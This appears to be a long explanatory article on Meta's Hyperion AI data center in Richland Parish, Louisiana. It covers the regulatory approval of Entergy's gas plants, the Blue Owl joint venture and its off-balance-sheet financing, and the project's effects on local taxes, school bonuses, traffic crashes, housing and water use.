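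Kunkel asked for a first term of 25 years, which would have reduced the unpaid share to about a sixth. Hand doubted that Meta would spend more than $10 billion in Richland Parish and then leave after 15 years, though he agreed that a utility has to plan for it. The buildings may well last 15 years, but Meta will have to replace the computers in them several times, and each time it can reconsider staying. When Commissioner Davante Lewis asked whether ratepayers would have to pay for the plants after 15 years if gas became too expensive to run them, Sisung said this was possible but unlikely.

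### Plants without competing bids

The Commission normally requires a utility to ask for competing proposals before building a plant, but Entergy asked for an exemption. Hand said that a full round of bidding would have added a year and that Louisiana needed to move fast to get Meta.

Entergy's lawyer, Skylar Rosenbloom, argued that the market had tested the price anyway. Entergy Texas had received three bids for the main generating equipment for a plant of its own, and Entergy Louisiana used the winning supplier. Entergy Louisiana also based the construction prices for the first two plants on the Texas project. It did seek bids to build the third plant, and the resulting price was slightly higher than the prices for the other two, which Rosenbloom took as a sign that the earlier prices were fair.

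This is decent evidence that Entergy didn't overpay for the parts and labor, but much weaker evidence that three Entergy-owned gas plants were the cheapest way to supply Meta. An open competition would have let other companies offer power from their own plants, or a mix of gas, solar and batteries. Entergy compared its plan with a few alternatives, including one with only renewables and one with only new transmission, but Kunkel called the analysis very limited. Outside offers would have been a useful check because Entergy has an incentive to build plants instead of buying power.

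### The shared line and the industrial customers

Opponents objected that all customers would pay for the $550 million of transmission work, which they said only Meta needed. At the same hypothetical rates, and spread over 30 years, the work would cost customers about $60 million in its first full year, a little under 2 percent of the $3.3 billion a year that Entergy Louisiana was then allowed to collect for costs other than fuel. Meta, as a customer, would pay part of that $60 million.

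May said the new investments would also reinforce the grid. The 500-kilovolt line will still be available to other customers if Meta leaves, but that doesn't show they would have chosen to spend $550 million on it. The settlement didn't change who pays for the line, but it bars Entergy from charging other customers for further major grid upgrades needed "solely" because of the campus. That protection might not cover an upgrade that also helps someone else.

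The Louisiana Energy Users Group, which represents about 28 industrial companies, including Dow, ExxonMobil and Shell, also opposed the plan. Two days before the vote, it wrote to the commissioners that Meta would increase Entergy's electricity needs in Louisiana by roughly 30 percent and expose existing customers to unprecedented cost and risk. It warned that those customers could end up subsidizing the data center. The companies want to keep their own bills down, but they don't oppose gas plants on principle and they employ specialists in utility contracts, so their objection is hard to dismiss as environmental politics.

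Hand replied that neither Entergy nor Meta wanted to shift costs to other customers, and that they had designed the minimum bill to prevent this. He added that Entergy's shareholders also carried risk, because the Commission could disallow imprudent spending. Miller thought the comparison was weak because shareholders might make less profit, while customers could have to pay for plants they didn't need.

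### Who settled, and for what

Commission staff reached a settlement with Entergy on July 2, 2025. Walmart, the Sierra Club and the Southern Renewable Energy Association joined an expanded version on July 11. *Direct Testimony* (Glick, 2025), written for the Sierra Club, had examined whether Entergy needed the plants and whether Meta would cover their full cost.

The staff mostly obtained information and the right to act on it later. Entergy must report quarterly on construction and tell the Commission within 30 days if it makes a material change to its contracts with Meta. The Commission can review the plants' final costs and disallow any that were imprudent. If Meta leaves, Entergy must try to maximize the value of the spare capacity and ask the Commission how to use any termination fee.

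The settlement's clean energy provisions fit the aims of the Sierra Club and the renewable energy association, though it doesn't list which party asked for which term. Entergy agreed to use its best efforts, within commercially reasonable limits, to apply for 500 MW of solar within six months and to have construction begin within a year. It also promised to propose adding wind to its fast-track purchasing process and, with some exceptions, to run its coal-fired Nelson 6 unit only when the market price justified it. The changes to Entergy's renewable energy tariff gave industrial customers a new pricing option and the choice of shorter contracts.

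The settlement allows but doesn't require Entergy to procure 1,500 MW of solar for Meta, with or without batteries. Hand said that Entergy had been looking for more solar for years and that most of the bids had exceeded the Commission's price limits.

The Commission also chose not to approve the contract between Entergy and Laidley. Entergy argued that the contract needed no approval because it only applied an existing rate schedule. Kunkel disagreed, saying that the contract added important terms that weren't in the schedule and that Entergy's application cited the contract more than 200 times. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Entergy Doesn’t Want Louisianans to Know How Expensive this Gas Project*, regulators in many other states do approve such contracts.

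Dana Shelton, a lawyer for the staff, came to see the lack of approval as an advantage. Because the Commission had never endorsed the contract's terms, it could still hold Entergy responsible if the company later weakened them. Miller thought this was risky because Entergy claimed that it could change the contract without the Commission's consent. If a court agreed, the Commission would learn that it had no power over the terms only after approving the plants. Shelton's approach leaves the Commission free to act later, but it depends on future commissioners being willing to make Entergy's shareholders pay.

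### The vote of August 20

An administrative law judge held a three-day hearing in July and was due to recommend a decision by October. Entergy and the other signatories asked the commissioners to vote in August without waiting for it. Hand said that Entergy would have asked them to approve the settlement whatever the judge recommended, so waiting would waste time. Miller answered that the parties had signed the settlement four days before the hearing and could have let the judge consider it there. Her argument is stronger because the commissioners lost an independent reading of a long and partly secret record. When asked whether a delay would have any benefit, Sisung said it would not.

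The commissioners met in Plaquemine, about 200 miles from the campus by road. The transcript from the Louisiana Public Service Commission (2025) shows that most members of the public who spoke asked for a delay or rejection. They worried about their bills, water and air pollution, and whether local people would get the jobs. Economic development officials spoke in favor. Rob Cleveland, head of the development organization for northeast Louisiana, said local shops and contractors had already gained business and three times as many companies were looking at the region as before the announcement.

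Foster Campbell, a Democrat whose district includes the campus, made the motion to approve. He talked mainly about poverty and young people who had to leave the region to find work. He acknowledged that no investment was risk-free but said he was willing to take a chance on this one. Mike Francis, the chairman, who grew up about 50 miles from the site, seconded the motion. Eric Skrmetta said the deal set a new standard for adding power plants without burdening the public, Jean-Paul Coussan praised the speed of the process, and all four voted yes.

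Lewis, a Democrat from Baton Rouge, cast the only vote against. He thought the minimum bill was a significant protection, and he was glad that Meta hadn't received a special rate. But he couldn't accept the utility building three gas plants itself, for a single customer, without competitive bids. He said too much about the deal was impossible to verify for him to be sure it served the public at the lowest cost. He wanted any future deal to include competitive bids, battery backup and a larger stake for shareholders, and to require the data center to adjust its power use to the needs of the grid.

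## July 2025 to early 2026: investors pay for the buildings and Meta rents them

On July 14, 2025, as the hearing on the three gas plants was starting, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on Facebook that Hyperion would scale up to 5 GW over several years. He said Meta was planning several such clusters and that just one of them "covers a significant part of the footprint of Manhattan". The Commission was deciding how to power a campus of about 2 GW, and the regional grid operator's planning documents listed it at 2.6 GW. Catherine Kunkel, in later testimony for the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists, said that no party had addressed the 5 GW figure in its testimony and that the commissioners hadn't considered it.

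On August 26, six days after the Commission approved the plants, President Donald Trump said at a Cabinet meeting that Meta would spend $50 billion on the project in Louisiana. He held up a picture, which he said Zuckerberg had given him, comparing the data center with Manhattan. Until then Meta had said publicly only that its investment would exceed $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Trump Says Meta to Spend $50 Billion on Louisiana Data Center*. Trump's figure was close to the one Meta gave almost a year later, so Meta was probably already considering the larger project when regulators approved power for the smaller one.

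### The venture and its bonds

Meta was also looking for outside investors to pay for the buildings. By late August, news reports said it was getting $29 billion from Blue Owl and Pimco, a large bond investor. In September, Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that lenders had competed hard for the deal because Meta was offering a special guarantee on the campus.

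Meta announced the joint venture on October 21. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80 percent of it and Meta owns 20 percent, and they will share about $27 billion of development costs in those proportions. The money is for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network infrastructure. Servers aren't included, so the AI chips are a separate expense. The financing also doesn't cover the expansion to 5 GW. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* gives the size of the campus as 2.064 GW.

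Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, and Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash. The venture then paid Meta about $3 billion, probably to bring Blue Owl's stake to 80 percent and Meta's to 20 percent. Meta gave that reason for a similar payment in a later venture with BlackRock in El Paso, Texas. If the same is true in Louisiana, the land and buildings were worth about $4.75 billion. The payment would have left Meta with $1.75 billion in the venture, a fifth of the $8.75 billion total. In its quarterly report for early 2026, Meta (2026) valued its stake at the end of 2025 at $1.83 billion, which is close to this estimate.

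Most of Blue Owl's share comes from borrowed money. Beignet Investor, a special-purpose vehicle (a company set up to own one project and borrow against it), holds the 80 percent stake, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Slashdot (2026). In October 2025, Beignet sold $27.3 billion of bonds that pay 6.58 percent interest and mature in 2049. Pimco bought $18 billion of them. According to Fortune (2025), BlackRock bought more than $3 billion. The Real Deal (2025) reports that Pimco soon sold more than $1 billion of its bonds at a profit.

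Estimates of Blue Owl's own investment differ. The Real Deal says Morgan Stanley arranged $2.5 billion in equity, while Matt Wirz of The Wall Street Journal says Blue Owl invested about $3 billion, in an article the two groups attached to their motion. Both amounts are well below the $7 billion in Meta's release, presumably because that figure includes some of the bond money.

Beignet also raised $5.7 billion more from the bonds than it needed for construction. Its share of the construction cost is 80 percent of $27 billion, or $21.6 billion. The extra money probably pays the interest until Meta starts paying rent in 2029. At 6.58 percent, that interest is about $1.8 billion a year, or more than $6 billion by mid-2029.

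Meta could have borrowed more cheaply itself. Wirz puts the yield on its comparable corporate bonds at 5.5 percent. On the full $27.3 billion, the difference is nearly $300 million a year, which Meta will pay indirectly because its rent has to cover the bond payments. Some of that may compensate investors for buying an unusually large and complicated bond. The rest is roughly what Meta pays for the right to leave and for keeping the debt off its books.

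### A short lease and a large guarantee

Investors who finance a data center usually want a tenant who can't leave until most of the debt is paid off. The first term is commonly 15 years, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026). Rating agencies give little or no weight to renewals that the tenant can refuse, and a right to leave at will is a "non-starter".

Meta has a separate lease for each property. The leases start in 2029 with a first term of only four years, and Meta can renew them for a total of up to 20 years. It has committed to about $12.31 billion of rent for the first term (about $3.1 billion a year), far too little to repay $27.3 billion of bonds with interest.

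The bonds nevertheless got an A+ rating from S&P, one notch below Meta's own AA-, largely because Meta also gave the venture a residual value guarantee. This is a tenant's promise to cover the shortfall if the property is worth less than an agreed sum when the tenant leaves. Meta calls this sum the threshold, and said it totals about $28 billion and decreases over time. If Meta ends or doesn't renew a lease and "certain other conditions" are met, it owes up to the difference between the property's threshold and its value at the time. Meta hasn't published the conditions or the schedule for lowering the threshold.

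The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations, up to the last date on which Meta can choose to leave. Meta can leave after 4, 8, 12 or 16 years. If it renews in year 16, it owes rent for the last four years, until the bonds are due in 2049, about 20 years after the leases begin.

S&P said, in a passage Kunkel quoted, that the guarantee "would be sufficient in most plausible cases" to repay the remaining debt. It said the main risk was that Meta would decide the campus was no longer critical to its AI strategy and leave before 2049. Meta also bears the construction risk, according to Global Finance's *The New Power Of Private Credit*. The private blogger findvalue23 writes in *Study* that Meta must start paying full rent on June 1, 2029, even if the buildings are late, and gets credits for the delay afterward.

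### If Meta leaves after four years

The example below assumes that Meta leaves the whole campus in 2033, after paying all the rent for the first term. It also assumes that Beignet repays the bonds in equal yearly amounts from 2029, which would leave it owing $24.2 billion in 2033. The example sets the threshold at $27.2 billion, enough to repay the bondholders and return $3 billion to Blue Owl. This follows Wirz's description of the guarantee, but the real threshold for 2033 is confidential. The example also assumes that Meta gets nothing back for its 20 percent stake, which will have cost it about $5.4 billion.

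| Value of the campus when sold | Meta pays under the guarantee | Bondholders get | Blue Owl gets | Meta's total cost, including rent and its stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $27.2 billion | $0 | $24.2 billion | $3.0 billion | $17.7 billion |
| $15 billion | $12.2 billion | $24.2 billion | $3.0 billion | $29.9 billion |
| $5 billion | $22.2 billion | $24.2 billion | $3.0 billion | $39.9 billion |

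Meta's total includes the $12.3 billion of rent it would have paid for four years' use of the campus. Blue Owl would also keep any dividends it had received from the rent. Its managing director Alexey Teplukhin told Wirz that the firm was aiming for "a fixed-income risk with an equity-like return", and the table shows how it could achieve that.

If one of the unpublished conditions wasn't met, Meta's guarantee wouldn't apply. A sale at $15 billion would then leave the bondholders $9.2 billion short, and Blue Owl would lose its entire $3 billion. The bondholders are therefore relying mainly on Meta's promise, and less on the resale value of a data center in rural Louisiana.

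Meta put its maximum loss from the venture at $45.99 billion as of March 2026. That is the sum of its $2.37 billion stake, the first term's rent, the full $28 billion guarantee and roughly $3.3 billion that it still had to contribute. Meta would lose that much only if it left before the guarantee threshold had begun to fall and the campus was then worth nothing.

The value of Meta's right to leave depends on why it leaves. If Meta's AI products fail but other companies still want data centers, the campus might sell for more than the threshold, and Meta could leave without paying anything under the guarantee. But if demand for AI collapses everywhere, the campus would probably sell for very little, and Meta would have to pay most of the guarantee. Its losses would then be close to those of a company that had borrowed the money and built the campus itself.

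A buyer would also need its own computers. Capacity, a trade publication, estimates that AI chips have a useful life of three to five years, so even if Meta left its first chips behind, they would be near the end of theirs by 2033. The venture would be selling buildings, cooling systems and a grid connection, which last longer than chips, but few companies could use a site this large.

### Why the debt isn't on Meta's balance sheet

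Meta had $58.7 billion of long-term debt on its balance sheet in March 2026. Including the $27.3 billion of Hyperion bonds would have increased that by nearly half. For Hyperion, the balance sheet showed only the value of Meta's stake, and Meta disclosed the rest in the notes to its financial statements.

Under US accounting rules, whether Meta must consolidate the venture (include it in its own accounts) depends largely on who controls the activities that most affect the venture's finances. Meta decided that these activities are remarketing decisions, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling properties. It said it doesn't have the power to direct them, so it doesn't consolidate the venture.

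There is a reasonable case for this. While Meta is the tenant, the leases largely fix the venture's income, and the biggest uncertainty is what the campus will be worth afterward. But the venture has to look for another tenant only if Meta leaves. Until then, Meta manages the construction and the property, uses every building and decides whether to renew. It has also promised to absorb much of any fall in the property's value. Someone could easily conclude from the same facts that Meta is in control.

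Companies record a lease liability when the lease begins, and they count optional renewals only if they are reasonably certain to use them. Meta's stated commitment covers only the first four years. The guarantee also stays off the balance sheet unless Meta thinks it will probably have to pay, and Meta says it won't.

These two judgments can both be right, although they seem to conflict, because Meta would owe money under the guarantee only if it left and the campus was worth less than the threshold. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that Meta will renew in 2033, and a 50 percent chance that the campus will be worth less than the threshold if it doesn't. Renewal is then far from certain, but the chance of a guarantee payment in 2033 is only 20 percent. The position would be harder to defend if Meta thought it was almost certain to stay, which is a fair suspicion given the size and purpose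 of the campus.

Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the decision not to consolidate the venture but flagged it in the 2025 annual report as a "critical audit matter", one of the hardest judgments it had to make. EY called checking the decision "especially challenging", according to Hills in *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*. Such a flag is rare for a specific, high-profile deal at a major client, according to the Journal report excerpted by Slashdot under the same title.

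*Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column in the bond-market publication IFR, went further. It argued that leaving the debt out of Meta's accounts is in tension with the risk investors thought they were taking when they bought the bonds. They had accepted Meta's promise as the main protection for their money. Jonathan Weil of The Wall Street Journal has suggested that the accounting understates how much capital Meta's AI infrastructure needs. *Beyond the hype*, from the accounting newsletter deepquarry, took Weil's criticism seriously but did not say whether Meta should consolidate the venture.

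Senators have worried more about the financial system than about Meta's accounts. On January 22, 2026, four Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren, wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heads the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which monitors risks to the financial system. In the letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they said AI investment appeared to far exceed any realistic near-term demand. Warren said special-purpose vehicles make a company look "healthier and less leveraged than it actually is", according to Bisnow's *4 Democratic Senators Call On Treasury Secretary To Probe Data Center Debt*. The senators wanted the council and the Treasury to compel financial institutions to hand over data on their AI-related debt.

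Meta's main answer is that it wants flexibility. According to MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told analysts before the deal that outside financing could support large data centers while leaving Meta room to adjust if its needs changed. Meta has also disclosed the guarantee, its reasons for not consolidating the venture and the $46 billion maximum loss. These disclosures weaken the charge that Meta is hiding the deal, at least from investors who read the notes, but they don't show that the balance sheet gives a good picture of what Meta could owe.

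Rating agencies have treated these deals differently. According to IFR, S&P's opinion allowed Meta to avoid any direct effect on its credit profile, which made leasing more attractive to other companies. Moody's later took a more conservative view of such deals.

By then, Hyperion was a small part of Meta's commitments. Meta's leases that hadn't yet begun came to $103.77 billion at the end of 2025, according to its annual report, and $182.88 billion three months later. The first lease term at Hyperion accounts for about 7 percent of the later figure. Moody's counted $662 billion of such leases across Meta, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle at the end of 2025, Fortune (2026) reported.

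In August 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that nine big technology companies had about $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments, mostly for AI. Peter Rudegeair and Peter Santilli found them in the footnotes of the companies' filings. FlowingData's *Trillions of dollars in AI spending not in the balance sheet yet* quotes their finding that this was about three times what the companies owed under existing leases and long-term borrowings. The commitments were also growing faster than the companies' capital spending, which had totaled about $600 billion over the previous year.

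The $3 trillion shouldn't be read as hidden loans. *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn*, for example, puts Meta's off-balance-sheet debt at about $420 billion. That estimate probably combines two lines in Meta's March filing, leases that hadn't begun and binding purchase contracts, which add up to $420.55 billion. Much of the second is for cloud computing, servers and other equipment that Meta hasn't yet received. Meta has to pay for them, but ordering servers is different from having already borrowed the money and spent it.

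Matt Britzman, an analyst at the British investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown, thinks the worry about hidden debt is overdone. In *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount*, he told City AM that these arrangements look modest beside the companies' cash flows. That is true of the Hyperion guarantee by itself, since Meta's operations brought in $32.2 billion of cash in the first quarter of 2026, more than the guarantee's $28 billion maximum. The comparison is less reassuring for Meta's commitments as a whole, because a fall in demand for AI could hurt many of the projects at once.

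Todd Castagno of Morgan Stanley, who worked on a similar analysis, told Axios that nobody yet knows what the assets will be worth in five years. He compared the situation to financing a car industry before anyone had seen what a car could do (*Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think*, 2026).

### Did the deal weaken the power guarantee?

The sale also made Laidley, the Meta subsidiary that had signed the 15-year power contract with Entergy, a subsidiary of Beignet, according to a motion that the Alliance for Affordable Energy and Union of Concerned Scientists filed with the Commission on January 14, 2026. The two groups asked the Commission to investigate whether this had weakened the protections for Entergy's other customers, and whether Meta or Entergy had misled the Commission.

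Much of their case was about Meta's separate guarantee to Entergy, which covers part of what Laidley owes under the power contract. They argued that no enforceable guarantee remained because Meta was no longer Laidley's parent. But a company that sells a business normally remains bound by its guarantee of that business's debts, unless the guarantee says otherwise. Brandon Scardigli, a spokesperson for Entergy, said Meta's guarantee remains "in full force" whatever happens to the project's financing. He called the groups' claim that customers were at risk "simply false", according to Richland Today's *Groups question Meta's financing deal* (2026), a reprint from The Advocate. A spokesperson for Meta could not be reached.

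Entergy is probably right about the guarantee, but the groups asked for documents that could have settled the matter. They wanted the current power contract, a guarantee signed by Laidley's new parent and a legal opinion on whether the guarantee was binding. They also wanted the Commission to subpoena Meta's financing agreements.

They had less support for saying that Meta was no longer bound for 15 years and could leave after four. Meta can leave the buildings after four years, but Laidley's separate contract with Entergy still runs to 2041, with a fee for ending it early.

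Kunkel described how the lease could still disrupt the power contract. If Meta left in 2033 and Beignet couldn't find a buyer, the rent that had been paying the campus's bills, including its power costs on Kunkel's reading of S&P, would stop. Laidley might then end the power contract without enough money to pay the fee. Kunkel couldn't tell whether Entergy or the investors would be paid first. Meta's guarantee to Entergy, which is capped, would matter most in this situation.

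At that point the three plants would be about four years old. With equal yearly repayments, about $2.8 billion of their cost would still be unpaid, compared with $1.85 billion when the contract is due to end in 2041. According to the motion, an early exit would increase stranded costs "exponentially". On these figures, they would rise by about half, or $900 million, before counting any termination fee or the value of the plants to other customers. That is still a good reason to check who would pay.

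The groups also found that someone had registered Beignet in Delaware on August 20, 2025, the day the Commission approved the plants. Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe* says Meta fundamentally changed the project's finances that day. Registering a company doesn't change a project's finances, and Meta didn't announce the joint venture until October. But the registration date and news reports about the financing three days later make it very likely that Meta was working on the deal while the Commission was hearing the case. They don't show that Entergy knew about it. Scardigli said the suggestion that Entergy had misled the Commission was "utterly without merit and false".

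If Entergy did know, the consequences could be serious. The groups cited a South Carolina case in which regulators barred a utility from recovering $1.962 billion of its spending from customers after finding that it had deliberately withheld information about a failing nuclear project. That utility had concealed problems with its own plant, however, while the secret in Louisiana was a customer's plan to finance its buildings.

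Commissioner Foster Campbell told The Advocate he was concerned about the deal but felt good about having "a financial backer in Entergy". But Entergy can ask its other customers to cover what Meta and Laidley don't pay. Davante Lewis, who had voted against the plants, said he would make sure the motion got a public discussion.

The Commission refused to investigate or to start a prudence review, which would have examined whether Entergy had acted reasonably and whether continuing to build the plants was still justified. Susan Miller, the groups' lawyer, said the refusal would encourage other technology companies to use similar deals. The Commission can question Entergy's handling of the contract later, but by then Entergy may have spent most of the money.

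## 2025 and 2026: what construction has done to Richland Parish

Since contractors broke ground in December 2024, Richland Parish has collected record taxes, and the roads near the site have become much more dangerous. Both changes affected Holly Ridge Elementary, which is less than a mile from the campus. Its teachers became eligible for bonuses of up to $50,000, and officials closed its front playground because of truck traffic.

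### Tax receipts and school bonuses

The parish taxes goods sold there and goods delivered there for use, such as dirt and concrete. Meta's equipment is largely exempt, but a company spokesperson said the parish receives part of the sales tax on construction materials, according to Goldman (2026) in *Meta’s $27 billion AI data center is causing chaos*.

Debby Cooper, who administers the tax, gave Richland Today the table's figures for the first two years, published in *Meta site impact felt in Richland Parish*. The Pelican Institute's *For the Children?* quotes The Wall Street Journal for the third year's figure, which came from the Northwest Louisiana Finance Authority.

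| Period | Sales and use tax collected | Stage of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Year to July 2024 | $19.3 million | Before construction |
| Year to July 2025 | $21.3 million | Construction starts partway through |
| First nine months of the next fiscal year | $42.9 million | Construction throughout |

Tax receipts rose by about 10 percent in the first of these years, and Cooper said much of the increase came from tax on goods delivered for use in the parish. At the nine-month rate, receipts would total about $57 million for a full year, 2.7 times the previous year's total. Meta separately paid the parish $22.4 million in tax in May 2026.

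Rob Cleveland, who runs the regional development organization GrowNELA, put the parish's sales tax collections much higher, at $38 million for the first quarter of 2026 alone, six times the year before, according to *Meta’s $50 Billion AI Data Center Already Driving Economic Growth* (Palermo, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the nine-month total. If the fiscal year starts in July, Cleveland's figure leaves only $4.9 million for the last six months of 2025, about half of what the parish collected in six months before construction. He may have counted different months or other payments. The finance authority's figure is safer to use.

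The school board gets 53 percent of the money, the police jury (the parish's governing council) 35 percent and law enforcement 12 percent, according to Newswav's *Thousands of Teachers Set for Massive Year-End Checks* (2026). On $42.9 million, that is about $22.7 million for the schools, $15 million for the police jury and $5.1 million for law enforcement.

School employees receive some of the schools' share as a yearly bonus. The largest was $10,200 in 2025 and $50,935 in 2026. Only vested, certified teachers qualified for the top amount, while other teachers and staff could get up to $17,000, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, which relied on reports in the Shreveport Times and The Wall Street Journal. Salaries in the district range from about $29,000 to $52,000, so the top bonus roughly doubled the pay of even the best-paid teachers. Sarah Morris, who teaches at Holly Ridge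 Elementary, told the Louisiana Radio Network that staff had expected an increase, "but nothing of this sort".

The top bonus grew about fivefold while receipts grew less than threefold. Newswav calls the payments "clean out" checks, so the district probably covers fixed costs first and then distributes what remains. A hypothetical fund that takes in $10 million and owes $8 million in regular pay has $2 million left for bonuses. If its income doubles and regular pay stays the same, it has $12 million left, six times as much. Bonuses would shrink just as sharply if receipts fell.

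Superintendent Sheldon Jones said in Meta's July announcement that, for the first time in his 30-year career, every teacher the district interviewed this year was fully certified. This is plausibly an early benefit of the bonuses, but it will take longer to see whether the teachers stay and whether students learn more.

The district can't spend the windfall freely. The board must spend most of its taxes on specific purposes such as salaries and safety. The only taxes it can use to maintain and operate its schools, according to the Richland Parish School Board (2026), are a property tax and a half-percent sales tax, which cover books, repairs and utility bills. Residents are due to vote on renewing both on December 12, 2026, so the district still needs voters' approval to keep collecting money for classroom supplies, even though it has just paid $50,000 bonuses.

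### Contracts, wages and new customers

Meta says it awarded $875 million in contracts to Louisiana businesses in the first year of construction and more than $1.6 billion by July 2026. These totals come only from Meta and cover the whole state, so they don't measure how much reached Richland Parish. Contractors may also spend much of this money on materials and workers from elsewhere.

The wage figures come from individual companies. Scott Holmes, owner of the charter bus company Mayo Tours, said in Meta's announcement that his fleet had grown from 40 coaches to 102 and that most of his drivers at the site earned over $80,000 a year. He put the region's median income at $42,000. GrowNELA directed Goldman to two companies in Monroe, the nearest city, about 30 minutes west of the site. ServiceMaster Action Cleaning had doubled its workforce, and Copeland Electric said the project had increased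 its hiring by about 40 percent. Meta and GrowNELA both promote the project and picked companies that had done well.

Tim and Lindsey Allen opened Holy Tacos in Rayville to feed construction workers and won regular catering jobs from Mortenson, one of the three main contractors. Goldman also found businesses that had struggled. Katie and Logan Stewart put more than $40,000 of their savings into a food truck near the site. At first they sold 100 to 120 orders a day. Then DPR, another main contractor, hired an out-of-state company to feed workers on the site, and the Stewarts' orders fell below 40. The food truck parks across from the main entrances charged $1,500 to $2,500 a month, which the Stewarts couldn't afford. They have since won a catering job with Meta and plan to keep going.

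Meta told Goldman that its contractors needed a caterer that could feed thousands of people, and that local vendors supplied more than 600 meals a day. About 3,700 workers were connected to the site at the time, so this was enough for one meal a day for roughly one worker in six. Meta's explanation is reasonable, but it means the smallest local businesses are the least able to win the largest contracts. Amber Perez, a local journalist and activist, thinks political connections matter too. She told Goldman that the best contractor with the best price doesn't necessarily win.

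People also disagree about who gets the construction jobs. Cleveland called complaints about the number of local jobs "silly", because several thousand jobs had already arrived and the parish had few alternatives. But those jobs don't necessarily go to people who already lived in the parish. *Meta's Data Center Will Be the Biggest in the U.S* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that residents of two nearby majority-Black towns fear the jobs aren't reaching them. Knowing how many parish residents are on the contractors' payrolls would largely address that concern.

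White and Black congregations have responded differently to the project. *Meta's $250B Louisiana Data Center Is the Most Expensive in U.S* (Mahoney, 2026) describes members of mostly white Baptist congregations praising it as providence and organizing meals for the workers. Many members of historic Black congregations have focused on affordable housing and protecting longtime residents. Jesse Washington, the mayor of Delhi, the parish's second-largest town, said white residents were receiving the benefits first.

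Meta is giving Louisiana Delta Community College $5 million for scholarships to prepare more local people for jobs at the data center. Everyone who graduates from a Richland Parish high school from 2026 on can get a full scholarship for data center trade courses. The first of these students have only just become eligible, so it is too early to know how many Meta or its contractors will hire.

### Traffic and crashes

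Police recorded 64 crashes on the roads around the site between January and mid-September 2025, compared with nine in all of 2024. Hawkins (2025) obtained the records for the Gulf States Newsroom, a group of public radio stations, and reported them in *Construction on Meta's largest data center brings 600% crash spike*. The increase is more than 600 percent even though the 2025 count covers only eight and a half months. At the same pace, the full year would have had about 90 crashes, ten times as many as 2024.

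Heavier traffic explains only part of the increase in crashes. The state transportation department counted 1,817 vehicles in one day outside Holly Ridge Elementary in February 2022 and 5,224 in July 2025, when school was out. If crashes had risen in proportion to traffic, there would have been about 26 in a year. The comparison is rough because nine crashes is a small baseline and each traffic count covers a single day. But even if 15 crashes a year were normal, the number would have grown sixfold while traffic roughly tripled.

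The crash reports suggest that bad driving was a large part of the problem. One truck driver tried to beat a train across the tracks, changed his mind and backed into another vehicle. A second truck driver told a deputy he had never had a driver's license. In August 2025 a dump truck carrying dirt ran off the road and hit a tree, killing the driver. Brian Wolshon, who studies highway safety at Louisiana State University, blamed the drivers and Meta, and said even the safest road couldn't prevent crashes by reckless drivers.

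Governor Landry visited in June 2025 and promised traffic controls. The state announced all-way stops at three intersections. Many of the crashes happened after that. Meta says it sets strict rules on speed and safety, and the transportation department says the company hasn't violated any permits or agreements. But Hawkins obtained documents in which Meta's subsidiary Laidley accepted responsibility for public safety around the work zone. Meta didn't answer questions about particular crashes.

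Tatjana Thompson, who lives across the road from the site, waits until evening to walk to her mailbox. "They think they run this road," she said of the drivers, some of whom park in her yard. The crash count ends in September 2025, so it doesn't cover the busier months of 2026.

### Rents and worker housing

In March 2026 Goldman reported about 3,700 workers connected to the site. By July, Mahoney put the number of construction workers in the parish at more than 7,000, over a third of its normal population. Some stay in hotels or in Monroe, and many live in RV parks that landowners and contractors have built for them.

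The largest housing project Goldman and Richland Today describe is a 130-acre complex by Mammoth Industries, with more than 300 RV sites, prefabricated rooms and a dining hall. Such projects reduce demand for local rentals somewhat, but they also change the areas around them. Goldman visited a dead-end road that until recently had only eight homes, where developers were building two RV parks with up to 700 hookups in total.

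The evidence that rents have risen comes mostly from individual accounts. Lee Brown, the parish assessor, told Richland Today that landlords' asking prices were keeping his office busy, but he gave no average. Erika James, who rents in a mobile home park in Monroe, told Goldman that her rent had gone up several times in six months. After she paid one day late, she received a notice to leave within five days. She said the owner told her husband that the real reason was to make room for other tenants. A sign outside the park welcomed Meta workers. The family paid a fee to stay, but James later received a message saying that the park wasn't renewing any leases.

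James's account links her trouble to the project fairly directly, but it concerns one mobile home park, and Goldman's article doesn't include a response from the park's owner. Sudden demand for thousands of places to live would normally push up rents in a small market, so other tenants are very likely paying more too. Only a survey of rents before and during construction could show how much more.

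Higher land values could eventually raise property taxes for homeowners. Dewanna Sanders, who lives about three miles from the site, has received several offers for her 600 acres. She would benefit from the higher price if she sold, but her tax could rise if she stays. The next reassessment is in 2028, and Brown said he would treat unusually high sales as outliers until they became a trend. He also said that higher prices for residential lots don't affect neighboring land that is still farmed.

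### Power cuts, dust and noise

Joseph and Robin Williams live across from the site. They told Hawkins that their electricity had started cutting off without warning, once for three days, and that their water sometimes turned "rust-colored". Entergy denied that construction had caused any outages in the area. The timing makes the couple's suspicion understandable, but rural power lines fail for many reasons. Neither side produced records that would settle the matter, such as Entergy's outage logs and repair reports for the couple's road. No test has traced the water's color to construction either.

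The dust and noise are less in doubt. Dorothy Lively, who lives by one of the main entrances, said dust and sand from the site get into her house and irritate her sinuses. A fourth grader at Holly Ridge Elementary said trucks made it hard to hear her teachers. Work continues around the clock, and Sanders can see the lights from her front steps. Hawkins and Goldman don't give measurements of air quality or noise, so these accounts can't establish how much the dust and noise have harmed anyone's health.

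### How much water the campus will use

Meta expects the campus to use 500 to 600 million gallons of water a year, according to *How much water will data center use?*, an Advocate article reprinted in Richland Today. That averages 1.5 million gallons a day, about what 17,000 residents use, and is more than three times as much as any data center in Meta's 2024 sustainability report used.

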